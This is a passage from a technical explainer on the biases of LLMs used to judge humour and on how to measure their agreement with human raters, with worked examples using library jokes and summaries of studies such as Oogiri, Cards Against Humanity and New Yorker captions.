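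Another approach is to use other models to estimate the correct scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) combines the ratings of several strong models and subtracts the result from the judge's score for its own response. This takes less work than collecting human ratings, but it will miss any preference that the judge shares with those models.

The most direct remedy is to use a judge from a model family that isn't competing. If several models judge each other, the developer can leave out each judge's votes on its own outputs or give them half weight. Taylor and colleagues built both options into their system. Neither option removes a judge's preference for models that write in a style similar to its own. Excluding every competitor from judging may also rule out the model with the best grasp of humour.

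### Preference for machine-written style

A judge can favour machine-written text even when another model wrote it. Tutone and colleagues tested this with 200 short stories. They took 100 at random from a Reddit forum where people write stories from prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each wrote 20 from other prompts on the forum.

The researchers collected 441 evaluations from 115 people, about 2.2 per story. Each evaluation rated creativity and ten related qualities from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Llama 3.3 70B, the judge, rated the same qualities. The researchers first asked it for all eleven scores in one prompt, but the scores were too strongly correlated, so they used a separate prompt for each quality. They did not tell the people or the judge who had written each story. The table shows the average ratings.

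| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
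| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two sets about equally on nine of the eleven qualities and rated the machine stories higher, by a statistically significant margin, on the other two, authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge rated the machine stories significantly higher on all eleven. It gave every machine story full marks on six qualities, including originality and creativity, so its scores on those six can't show which of the five models writes best.

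The judge preferred machine stories more strongly than people did on nine qualities. On novelty, for example, the judge scored machine stories 0.70 points higher than human stories, while people scored them 0.15 points higher. But the difference on overall creativity was about the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for people, and the difference on elaboration was smaller for the judge. The maximum score of 5 may hide a stronger preference on these two qualities, because the judge already gave the human stories 4.90 for creativity and 4.86 for elaboration.

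The judge was also poor at ranking the human stories. The rank correlation between its scores and people's ratings was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. People's ratings of creativity were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration. The judge may therefore have rated stories as more creative because they were more detailed.

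#### Text statistics and a possible mechanism

Tutone and colleagues also tested seven statistics that a program can compute from a text. One of them, the Creativity Index, measures how little of a text already exists on the web. For each length from 5 to 12 words, a program calculates the share of the text's words that aren't part of any passage of at least that length found in a huge web collection. The index is the sum of these eight shares. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07, and it did not exceed 0.11 for any other quality. Stories with fewer existing phrases were therefore rated barely more creative, though copying whole phrases may still make a story unoriginal.

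The strongest positive correlation for any statistic was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and ratings for elaboration. Stories with more varied vocabulary were rated slightly lower for originality and surprise, although these correlations could be due to chance. Each story had only about two ratings, so even a good statistic could not have correlated very strongly with the average ratings.

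Judges may favour machine-written text because it is easier for them to predict, which would also help to explain self-preference. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's words are to a model. When the researchers calculated it with the judge's own model, stories with higher perplexity tended to get lower scores on every quality, including originality and novelty. But machine stories may be more predictable and also score higher for some other reason, so the correlation doesn't prove that predictability raises scores.

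#### How far the result goes

This bias is a preference for machine style rather than "self-preference", as the paper calls it, because Llama 3.3 wrote none of the stories. The study used only this open-weight judge (a model anyone can download), and newer or proprietary judges may behave differently. The two sets of stories also came from different prompts, and only the machine stories had a required length (200 to 500 words).

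Translation may have affected the human ratings. About 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers, and the stories were available in English and Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories into Italian, so raters who chose Italian read them in the model's wording. This could have made the two sets seem more alike to people than to the judge.

Other studies also suggest that judges favour machine-written text. In the Oogiri study, people rated jokes by middling human contestants slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's (1.91 against 1.80). All three judges reversed this order, with GPT-4.1 giving the human jokes 2.60 and Gemini's 2.95. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews first, but a Qwen judge rated them at 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's at 2490. On the usual scale for such ratings, a gap that large means the judge would almost never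 prefer the human reviews to GPT-5.2's. However, *Puns Lost in Translation*, citing 2025 work by Balog and colleagues, describes the wider evidence for this bias as mixed.

Labels can push judges in the opposite direction. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals (2025) had people and models judge literary passages by Raymond Queneau and GPT-4, with correct labels, false labels or none. In a second study with 14 models, labelling a text as human-written raised the models' preference for it by 25.8 percentage points, whichever model had written the other text. *Same Text, Different Filename* also found that human names earned higher scores than model names, but the effect of a rival model's name varied between documents. The developer should therefore remove names from prompts, including names in filenames, although this won't correct the preference for machine style, which doesn't depend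 on labels.

To test for that preference, a developer can pair human and machine jokes that library users rated equally funny. An unbiased judge should pick each kind about half the time. If the judge being tested picks the machine joke in 35 of 50 pairs, the developer could require a larger lead before accepting that a machine joke is better than a human one. This corrects the average difference between human and machine jokes but not the order of jokes within each group. The bias matters less when every joke comes from a model, but a model with an especially typical style may still gain an advantage.

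### Culture and language

A judge learns what is funny from its training data, which represents some cultures more than others, and from later training on what is acceptable. Ajayi and Mitra warn that judges trained mostly on Western text may undervalue other traditions of humour. They couldn't measure how much, because all the jokes in their test were in English.

*Cards Against Humanity* makes differences in taste easy to see. Four of the five models picked jokes about bodies 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for players. All five picked jokes about politics and society 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 14% for players. GPT-5.2 had a different bias, picking sexual jokes 15% of the time, compared with 24% for players. Gemini 3 Flash gave no usable answer in 2.8% of rounds, probably because of its content filters. Even a few refusals can distort a test if they all involve one type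 of joke.

Fettach and colleagues found no sign that the models matched some demographic groups much better than others, but the sample was too small to detect small differences. The players were also mostly Western, so the results don't show how well the models match readers elsewhere.

Judges can also exaggerate a social norm. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) had people and LLM judges rate how acceptable jokes were on a scale from 1 to 5. All raters gave lower scores to jokes that someone from a privileged group told to someone from a marginalised one. Scores dropped by 0.78 points for people, 0.70 for a Llama judge and 1.16 for GPT-4o. People show the drop too, so it isn't itself a bias, but GPT-4o's was about 50% larger than theirs. The human figure comes from only two annotators per joke, so another pair might have produced a different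 one.

Biases can also change with the language. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges gave the same verdict in both orders for 60% of English comparisons and 73% of Urdu ones. A developer who has tested a judge in English therefore needs to repeat the order-swap test in every other language.

To test for cultural skew, the developer needs ratings of the same jokes from each intended audience. Suppose the judge rates jokes about late fees 0.2 points higher than British library users do, and 0.9 points higher than readers in a country where libraries never charged fees. The developer can then fit a separate correction for each group. Naming the audience in the prompt is easier, but telling a model to imitate particular groups made little difference in the work on *New Yorker* captions. Even a good correction for a country doesn't account for differences between the people in it.

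### Panels of judges

Another common remedy is to combine several judges. Suppose three judges each have a 70% chance of picking the joke that readers prefer. A majority vote will be right in 78% of cases if their mistakes are independent (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3), but in only 70% if they all make the same mistakes.

With scores, the benefit depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. If each of *k* judges has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the panel's average is

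σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*].

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to 20% of σ², the variance for a single judge. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 68% of σ², and adding more judges can't bring it below 60%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as adding half a point to every machine-written joke.

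The judges of *Guardian* summaries often disagreed about single pairs, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.52, but ranked the summarising models in broadly the same order. A panel of judges could cancel out some of those disagreements, but it would not reliably remove a bias that most of the judges shared, which was to favour the summary placed next to the article.

The party-game study is a stronger warning about humour. Any two models chose the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, but the models matched the human player in only 13% to 18%, compared with 10% for random choice. Fettach and colleagues compared the models' choices across different shuffles of the cards, so a shared preference for one position can't explain the agreement between models. Shared topic preferences may explain part of it.

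The gap partly reflects the human data, since each round records only one player's choice and two players might not have agreed often either. But a program that ignored the sentence to be completed and always picked the card with the best record in other games matched players 19% of the time. All five models did worse, so they missed a pattern in human taste that you can find by simple counting, and a vote among them could easily miss it too.

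One strongly biased judge can also skew a panel's combined ranking. Taylor and colleagues pooled the rankings of three judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini's own translations came first for 50.9% of puns. The other two judges had ranked them first for only 40.1% and 29.0%. Excluding Gemini's rankings of its own translations would reduce this effect.

Before building a panel, a developer can compare each judge's verdicts with human ratings to see which jokes it gets wrong. Suppose two judges are each wrong about 30 of 100 pairs of library jokes. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong about roughly 9 pairs. If they are both wrong about 25, the second judge adds little, and a less accurate judge with different errors may be more useful. This check needs human ratings because, without them, a mistake that every judge makes looks the same as a correct verdict they all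 agree on.

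## Measuring how well the judge agrees with people

A developer who has checked the library judge for bias still doesn't know how often it agrees with library users, or whether that is often enough for it to replace them as raters. To find out, the developer needs to measure both how well the judge agrees with people and how well people agree with each other.

### Setting up the comparison

The test needs jokes that people have rated and that played no part in building the judge. Suppose library users have rated 300 jokes. The developer can use 200 of them to adjust the prompt, the checklist and the weights, and keep the other 100 for one final test. Jokes about the same headline should all go in the same set, because a judge tuned on ten puns about "fine" will do better on the eleventh. If the developer changes the prompt after seeing the result and tests on the same 100 jokes again, the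 new result will probably overstate how well the judge agrees with people.

The two figures also have to be comparable. Suppose the ratings of any two of seven readers correlate at 0.5, and the judge's ratings correlate at 0.6 with the readers' average. The judge's figure is higher only because an average is less noisy than one reader's ratings. A typical reader in this group would correlate at about 0.65 with the average of the other six. A fair comparison leaves out one reader at a time and correlates both that reader's ratings and the judge's with the average of the rest.

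Noise in the human ratings limits how strongly any judge can correlate with them. If a panel's average rating has reliability *R*, a judge that matched readers' true average ratings exactly would still correlate with the panel's average at only √*R*. For the seven JEST writers, this limit is √0.82, or about 0.91. For a single writer it is √0.39, or about 0.62, so a correlation of 0.6 would be excellent against one writer but mediocre against the panel.

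*MemeBench* (2026), a test of how well models interpret memes, reports how closely people agree with each other and with automated judges on each criterion in its checklists. On 150 responses, kappa between people ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 across four criteria. A Gemini judge's kappa with people was 0.05 to 0.07 lower on each criterion, and a GPT judge's was 0.08 to 0.11 lower. Agreement is high because the criteria concern what a meme means rather than how funny it is.

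A single overall figure for agreement can obscure criteria on which people don't agree at all. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (2026), three people scored 50 machine-written explanations of articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. The intraclass correlation of their average was 0.78 for the target of the satire, 0.36 for the quality of the explanation and −0.11 for the account of the article's surface story. The judge's scores correlated significantly with people's on five of the six dimensions but not on the surface story, where people's own ratings were inconsistent. The judge also gave all the models tested similar average scores for the surface story, so the explanations may have differed too little for anyone to rank them.

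The choice of raters can matter even more. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Ratings from the judge, Qwen2.5-32B from 2024, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, depending on the quality rated, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at more than 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. From the smallest Qwen judge to the largest, the average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.55 with the experts but never exceeded 0.06 with the crowdworkers.

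Expertise may not be the cause, because the experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second round. But a developer who reports that a judge "agrees with people" should say who those people were and how they did their ratings.

Before running the final test, the developer should write down which raters, statistic and kinds of joke it will use, and what result would count as a pass. A developer who chooses from six criteria and three statistics afterwards can easily find a combination that looks good.

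### What the humour studies found

Three studies compared judges with people on very different material.

| Material | Judges | Judge with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese Oogiri replies | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 (spring 2025) | Rank correlation 0.17 to 0.27 | Not reported |
| *Cards Against Humanity* | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 (second half of 2025) | Same card in 13% to 18% of rounds | Not measurable |
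| Croatian tweets | GPT-4 (2023), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Kappa 0.28 | Kappa 0.27 |

#### Oogiri

In Oogiri, players give funny replies to a topic or picture. For each of 200 topics, *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* collected eight replies: three human replies (those with the most, an average number of, and the fewest votes on a website), a popular reply to a different topic, a serious reply by GPT-4.1, and a humorous reply by each of the three models. Four native Japanese speakers rated every reply from 0 to 4 on six qualities, including funniness. The same models then rated the replies using the same instructions.

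The rank correlation with people's funniness ratings was 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini. Noise in the human ratings can't explain such low correlations, because differences between the eight kinds of reply account for about 41% of the variance in those ratings. Giving every reply the average human score for its kind would therefore have produced a Pearson correlation of about 0.64 with people's ratings. The judges' Pearson correlations were between 0.24 and 0.29.

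Replies to the wrong topic accounted for much of the disagreement between the judges and people. People gave them an average of 0.68 for funniness, the lowest of the eight kinds of reply. GPT-4.1 gave them 2.41, Claude 2.18 and Gemini 3.29. Gemini's score was almost as high as its average for the best human replies (3.36). These replies were real jokes that had nothing to do with the topic, so the judges seem to have rated each joke largely without considering the topic.

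One possible reason is that people's ratings of funniness were most closely related to empathy, which the study defines as how relatable a reply is, while all three judges' ratings were most closely related to novelty. Replies to the wrong topic are unexpected, and GPT-4.1 gave them its highest average score for novelty. People gave them 0.73 for empathy. These correlations come from a mixture of good, bad and irrelevant replies, so they don't prove that people would choose a relatable joke over a novel one when both fit the topic.

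The judges agreed with people most on the serious replies, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.48. Among the most popular human replies, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.06, so the judges' scores had almost no relation to which of these jokes people liked more. The judges ordered the three levels of human reply with 51% to 54% accuracy. The paper describes this as some ability, but if the accuracy is calculated over pairs of replies, guessing would score 50%.

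Results also differed between written topics and pictures, which a developer would miss by pooling the two. People rated the best human replies higher for pictures (2.67 against 2.46), while Claude rated them higher for written topics (2.95 against 2.61).

#### *Cards Against Humanity*

Fettach and colleagues used 4,947 rounds from games people played online for fun, excluding rounds in which the player took less than 10 seconds or more than 120 seconds to choose. Claude Opus 4.5 matched the player's choice most often.

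Since a random choice would match in 10% of rounds, correcting for chance, as kappa does, makes the results easier to compare with those for tweets. After this correction, agreement was 0.03 to 0.09 between a model and a player, and 0.13 to 0.39 between two models. The models' shared habits explain part of the difference. A simple statistical model given only the positions and topics of the cards, without the sentence to complete, predicted Grok 4's choice in 36% of rounds.

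There is no figure for how often two human players would match, because each round has only one player. The best model is close to human level if they would match in 20% of rounds, but far below it if they would match in 50%.

#### Croatian tweets

For the Croatian data, twelve native speakers labelled 6,000 tweets as humorous or not, with two people labelling each tweet independently. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the same tweets, using one English prompt with four Croatian examples. The average kappa was 0.27 between two people, 0.28 between a model and a person, and 0.63 between the two models.

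By this measure a model could stand in for one of the annotators, though the annotators themselves agree little with each other. Agreement also varied widely across the six batches of tweets, each labelled by its own pair of annotators. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.41 between people, and from 0.11 to 0.52 between a model and a person. If the two models labelled like two more human annotators, the kappa between them would be expected to be about 0.27. Their much higher agreement means they share a way of labelling that people don't, so a second model adds less information than a second person would.

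A thirteenth person settled the cases where two annotators disagreed. The models' kappa with the final labels was 0.20, while the annotators' was 0.59. This comparison is unfair to the models because when both annotators gave the same label, it became the final label, so they matched it automatically.

#### Humour and identity

In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, models wrote a listener's reaction to a joke. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored the reactions from 1 to 5 on how warmly the listener received the joke, how alert the reaction was to possible offence, and how well it suited the listener's identity. The researchers checked GPT-4o's scores against human annotations and a Llama 3 judge. The three criteria require different kinds of judgement, so a judge that agrees with people on one may not agree with them on the others.

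### Why the results differ so much

Distinguishing jokes from ordinary prose is easier than ranking good jokes, so the mix of texts strongly affects how well a judge appears to agree with people. JEST's newer judges had rank correlations of up to 0.78 with the writers' ratings, but its unfunny texts read like news. Some of the unfunny texts in the Oogiri set were misplaced jokes, which a judge can't identify as unfunny by their style.

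Even with the same judge and audience, agreement depends on how far apart the two items are in quality. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* tested GPT-4o on pairs of captions from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. When one caption was in the top ten and the other ranked between 1000 and 1009, GPT-4o picked the higher-ranked one in 67.3% of pairs. When the captions came from ranks 30 to 39 and 300 to 309, accuracy was 53.9%, little better than guessing. Picking the best of twelve decent library jokes, as a developer might, is closer to the second task.

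The raters also differ between studies. JEST used professional joke writers, HumorRank used three students, and the Croatian study used pairs of native speakers with short written guidelines.

Language and culture probably affect agreement, since the judges read Japanese, Croatian and English. But no study here gave the same judge equivalent jokes in several languages with comparable raters, so nobody can separate this effect from the others.

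Agreement with people also depends on the judge model, as the poor result of the smallest GPT-5 model in JEST showed. None of these comparisons with human raters used a judge from the second half of 2026. The low Oogiri figures are for models from early 2025. Current models may do better, but a developer can only find out by testing them on jokes that people have rated.

### Deciding whether the judge can replace a rater

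"Kappa was 0.45" doesn't tell a developer whether to stop hiring raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test for that decision, which they call the alt-test. It needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 texts. With library jokes, it would work like this:

1. Leave out one reader, Ann. For each joke, measure how close Ann's rating is to the other readers' ratings, and how close the judge's rating is.
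2. Calculate the share of jokes on which the judge is at least as close as Ann, and the share on which Ann is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is greater than Ann's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of the judge.
4. Repeat this for every reader and correct the results for the number of tests. If the judge passes against at least half of the readers, it can replace one.

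Suppose that on 100 jokes the judge is closer on 30, Ann is closer on 25 and they tie on 45. The judge's share is 75% and Ann's is 70%. With ε at 0.1, the test statistic is

*t* = (0.70 − 0.75 − 0.1) / (0.744/√100) = −2.02,

where 0.744 is the standard deviation of the difference on individual jokes. The probability of so low a value, if the judge were really worse than Ann by the full allowance, is about 2%. The judge therefore passes against Ann, before the correction for several tests. With ε at 0, *t* would be only −0.67 and it would fail. The allowance can decide the result, so the developer has to fix it beforehand.

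The test assumes that the same people rate all the texts, which rarely happens with crowdworkers. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their program draws texts at random, with repeats allowed, and picks three human ratings for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, replaces one rating per text with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats this several hundred times. The judge passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions,

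α(with judge) − α(people only) + 0.1 × (1 − α(people only)) > 0.

The judge may therefore increase disagreement by up to a tenth. If alpha among library users is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is a tenth of that, or 0.06, so alpha with the judge has to stay above about 0.34. Because the margin grows as people agree less, the test becomes too easy when they hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, and found that about 100 texts are often enough.

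Eighteen models were tested on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and collection. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95. Gemini 3.7 Flash passed on 14 of 20 collections, and the two GPT-5.6 models passed on 8 and 9 of 17.

Their main results include no collection of jokes. The closest is a set of texts labelled for irony, where alpha was 0.20 among people, 0.22 with GPT-5.6 Terra as one of the three raters, and 0.19 with Gemini 3.7 Flash as one. On ratings of persuasiveness, alpha fell from 0.31 among people to 0.15 with GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.07 with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and no model passed. Subjective tasks evidently differ too much to assume that a judge that passes on one will pass on another.

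Existing humour data could support both tests. JEST's seven writers all rated the same 80 texts, which suits the alt-test. The Oogiri replies have four ratings each, which suits the newer test. The Croatian tweets have only two independent labels each, too few for either test.

Both tests check whether the judge could replace one of several raters, so a pass doesn't justify replacing them all, as a developer who wants to save money will usually do. Three readers have different tastes, so some of their errors cancel out, but a judge that overrates novelty will do so on every joke. It is safer to keep a few human ratings in each new batch.

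### Bringing the judge closer to readers

The simplest approach is to describe a sense of humour in the prompt. Goes, Sawicki and colleagues had GPT-4 rank puns in groups of five under seven descriptions in *Is GPT-4 Good Enough to Evaluate Jokes?* (2023). One description was blank, one called the model a humour expert, and four described styles such as affectionate or aggressive humour. For the last, they showed GPT-4 a set of 200 jokes with their average human scores and asked what description would help to match those scores. The model described a judge who likes wordplay and dislikes crude jokes.

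That description worked best, but its scores had a rank correlation with people's ratings of only 0.16 to 0.31. The blank description, the expert and two of the styles showed no correlation distinguishable from zero. Instructions that explained or illustrated scores of 1, 3 and 5 lowered the average correlation. Goes and colleagues point out that only one joke in their data had an average above 3, so most of this guidance concerned jokes the judge never saw. It helped to add examples rated 2.2 and 2.4, where many of the jokes fell. A developer writing a library prompt should choose examples from the middle of the range as well as its ends.

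Personas also helped little in the *New Yorker* study. Its team tried nine, including lawyers, a literature student and the magazine's former cartoon editor. The best persona raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5%, a difference of six pairs in a sample of 200. Every persona made o3-mini less accurate.

Training on human choices worked much better. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons and tested it on 100 other cartoons. The input was a description of the cartoon, the two captions and, in one version, an explanation of each joke written by another model, o1-preview.

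| Judge | Easy pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, tuned, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

Tuning contributed most of the gain. Almost a quarter of the cartoon descriptions contained mistakes, but correcting them added only about one point to the tuned model's accuracy. The tuned judge slightly beat the average expert on both kinds of pair. However, the experts saw only 50 cartoons, and their pairs came from slightly different ranks. They also had no training on this crowd's votes, while the model had thousands of examples. The tuned judge was still wrong on more than a third of close pairs.

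A judge tuned on one kind of humour may also fail on others. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a small scorer trained on *New Yorker* caption ratings, which learned to rank captions from contests it hadn't seen. On witty replies from conversations, its rankings correlated negatively with those of a model that predicted when an audience would laugh. This comparison is mostly between two models, and the only human check was by one of the paper's authors, who agreed more often with the audience model. Still, the result is consistent with the finding that weights from Reddit worked poorly for other audiences. A judge tuned on cartoon captions needs a new test before it rates other kinds of jokes.

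### When a reliability figure describes the texts

Some statistics can be calculated from a judge's answers alone, which makes them tempting when human ratings are scarce. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the questions on a checklist rank the texts. In a simplified form, with *K* questions and an average correlation of *r* between the answers to two questions, it is

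*Kr* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*).

This formula doesn't use the correct answers. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) showed why this matters, using short science answers written so that the correct response to every checklist question was known. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025, judged 180 of them on ten questions each and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would have scored almost the same, so the 0.52 here is not evidence that the judge was unreliable.

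The KR-20 figure mostly reflected how much the texts differed in quality. The average correlation between two questions was 0.098, so the formula for ten questions gives 0.98/1.88, or 0.52. In simulations with the same error rate, Zhu changed only how much the texts differed in quality, and KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. If twelve library jokes are all about equally good, even a perfect judge's checklist answers will have a low KR-20.

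Mistakes can also make KR-20 look better. Random errors would have lowered it to about 0.47, but the judge's errors were concentrated in certain texts and questions, which raised it to 0.52. A library judge that wrongly answered yes for every joke mentioning Bolivia would also look consistent.

A developer who wants to report KR-20 should also calculate it on human answers to the same checklist, and say how much the jokes varied. The judge's false-yes and false-no rates show its own errors more clearly than KR-20 does. Haiku answered yes to 10.4% of the questions where the correct answer was no, and no to 0.1% of those where it was yes. Five of the 130 checklist questions accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

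### Correcting the share of jokes judged funny

These error rates can also correct a judge's totals. Suppose that the judge calls 50% of a chatbot's jokes funny. On a sample that people have checked, it recognises 80% of the jokes that people find funny (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of those they don't (its specificity). If *p* is the true share of funny jokes, the judged share is

*q* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

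Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4.

The true rate is 40%, so 400 out of 1,000 jokes are funny. The judge accepts 320 of those and 180 of the 600 unfunny ones, for a total of 500, or 50%. The correction applies only to the total and doesn't identify which 180 of the accepted jokes are unfunny.

The corrected rate is less certain than it looks, because the error rates are estimates. If they come from 200 jokes that people checked, 80 of which they found funny, the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 40% runs from about 26% to 54%. If those 200 jokes were a random sample of the chatbot's output, the developer would do better to ignore the judge and use the human ratings alone. These also give a rate of 40%, but with a narrower interval, from about 33% to 47%.

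The formula is more useful when one checked sample has to be used for several later chatbots. It then assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on each of them, which won't hold if the judge favours one chatbot's style. Suppose a second chatbot writes in a style the judge likes, so specificity falls to 0.6 on its jokes. A judged rate of 50% would then mean a true rate of 25%. A developer who used the old specificity would report 40% for both chatbots. Checking a small sample from each new chatbot guards against this.

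With the original error rates, a judged rate of 25% gives a true rate of −10%, which is impossible. A result slightly below zero may be due to chance, but one far below zero means the error rates don't fit the new jokes. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge accepts funny and unfunny jokes equally often, and the formula divides by zero.

### What "true" means when people disagree

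A true rate of 40% can mean different things. Suppose a chatbot writes ten jokes. If every library user likes the same four and dislikes the other six, 40% of the jokes are funny by any definition. But if each joke amuses a different 40% of users, none amuses a majority, so the true rate by majority vote is 0%, even though a user who reads all ten will laugh at four on average.

The right definition depends on the product. The majority's reaction may matter for a newspaper that prints one joke for everybody, while the average chance of a laugh may matter more for a chatbot that tells jokes to one person at a time. The developer has to choose the definition before collecting the checked sample, because sensitivity and specificity depend on it. When every joke amuses 40% of users, a judge that gives one verdict per joke can't predict which users will laugh, so the correction formula fails for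 individual reactions.

Other signals come from decisions that people make for their own reasons. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses several for humour, including upvotes on Reddit jokes, removals by moderators and a television show's decisions to cut sketches after dress rehearsal. But a moderator may remove a funny joke for breaking a rule, and a producer may cut a good sketch because the show is running long. The sample matters here too. The upvote task used only jokes of at least 200 characters, a limit that left 48,802 out of 383,786 and would have excluded all the library jokes.

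Developers using a replacement test must also decide whose opinions count. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that followed the larger of two groups of raters passed easily while ignoring the smaller group. They suggest running the test within each group when both matter. When raters aren't labelled by group, they offer a stricter version that also fails a judge for making the panel agree too much. For the Bolivia joke, which half the readers loved and half didn't follow, a judge could instead predict the share of readers who will give each rating. The developer would then compare its predictions with all the individual ratings.

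## Using a judge's scores to select or train outputs

A developer can also use a judge's scores to improve jokes. One way is best-of-many selection, where a model writes several candidates and the developer keeps the one the judge rates highest, as in the contest system that wrote 50 jokes per task. The other is to train the model with the judge's verdicts as a reward, so that it writes more jokes that the judge rates highly. The judge's mistakes matter more in both cases than in measurement, because they determine which jokes readers see.

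### Why the top joke may be the judge's largest error

Suppose that library users and a judge rate the five library responses from 0 to 3:

| Response | Readers' average | Judge's score | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia joke | 2.5 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Fee joke | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Pun | 1.2 | 1.3 | +0.1 |
| Polished pun | 1.1 | 2.6 | +1.5 |
| Remark | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 |

The judge's scores are within 0.2 points of the readers' on four of the five responses, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.70. But selection keeps only the response the judge scores highest, which is the polished pun. Readers give that pun 1.1, lower than the 1.36 that a response picked at random would average.

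A joke can get a high score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the top scorer among many candidates has usually benefited from both. Suppose that quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. The selected joke will then, on average, be better than a random candidate by

*r* × *c*ₙ × σ,

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's scores and the readers' for jokes about the same headline, and σ is the standard deviation of the jokes' quality. The constant *c*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.63 for 12 and 2.51 for 100. A perfect judge has an *r* of 1, so a judge with an *r* of 0.5 achieves half of the possible improvement. Only a quarter (*r*²) of the winner's lead in the judge's scores then reflects quality, and the rest is error.

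Under these assumptions, adding candidates always helps. But it can do harm if the judge gives the top score to a rare kind of text that doesn't deserve it. If one candidate in 50 is of this kind, the judge will pick such a text about 8% of the time from 4 candidates and 87% of the time from 100.

### Agreement as a predictor of good selection

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference scores released with the data, yet choosing the highest-scoring answer achieved only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would have made over random choice. GPT-5 picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% expected from guessing.

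The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation in scores was between prompts. Some prompts got poor answers from every model, and GPT-5's scores matched the reference scores on those prompts, but that doesn't help to choose between four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. From that, the formula above predicts 27% of the possible improvement, not far from the 21.0% that Landesberg found. A developer should therefore calculate a joke judge's agreement with readers separately for each headline, because otherwise a judge whose scores only reflect which headlines are easy to joke about can look useful.

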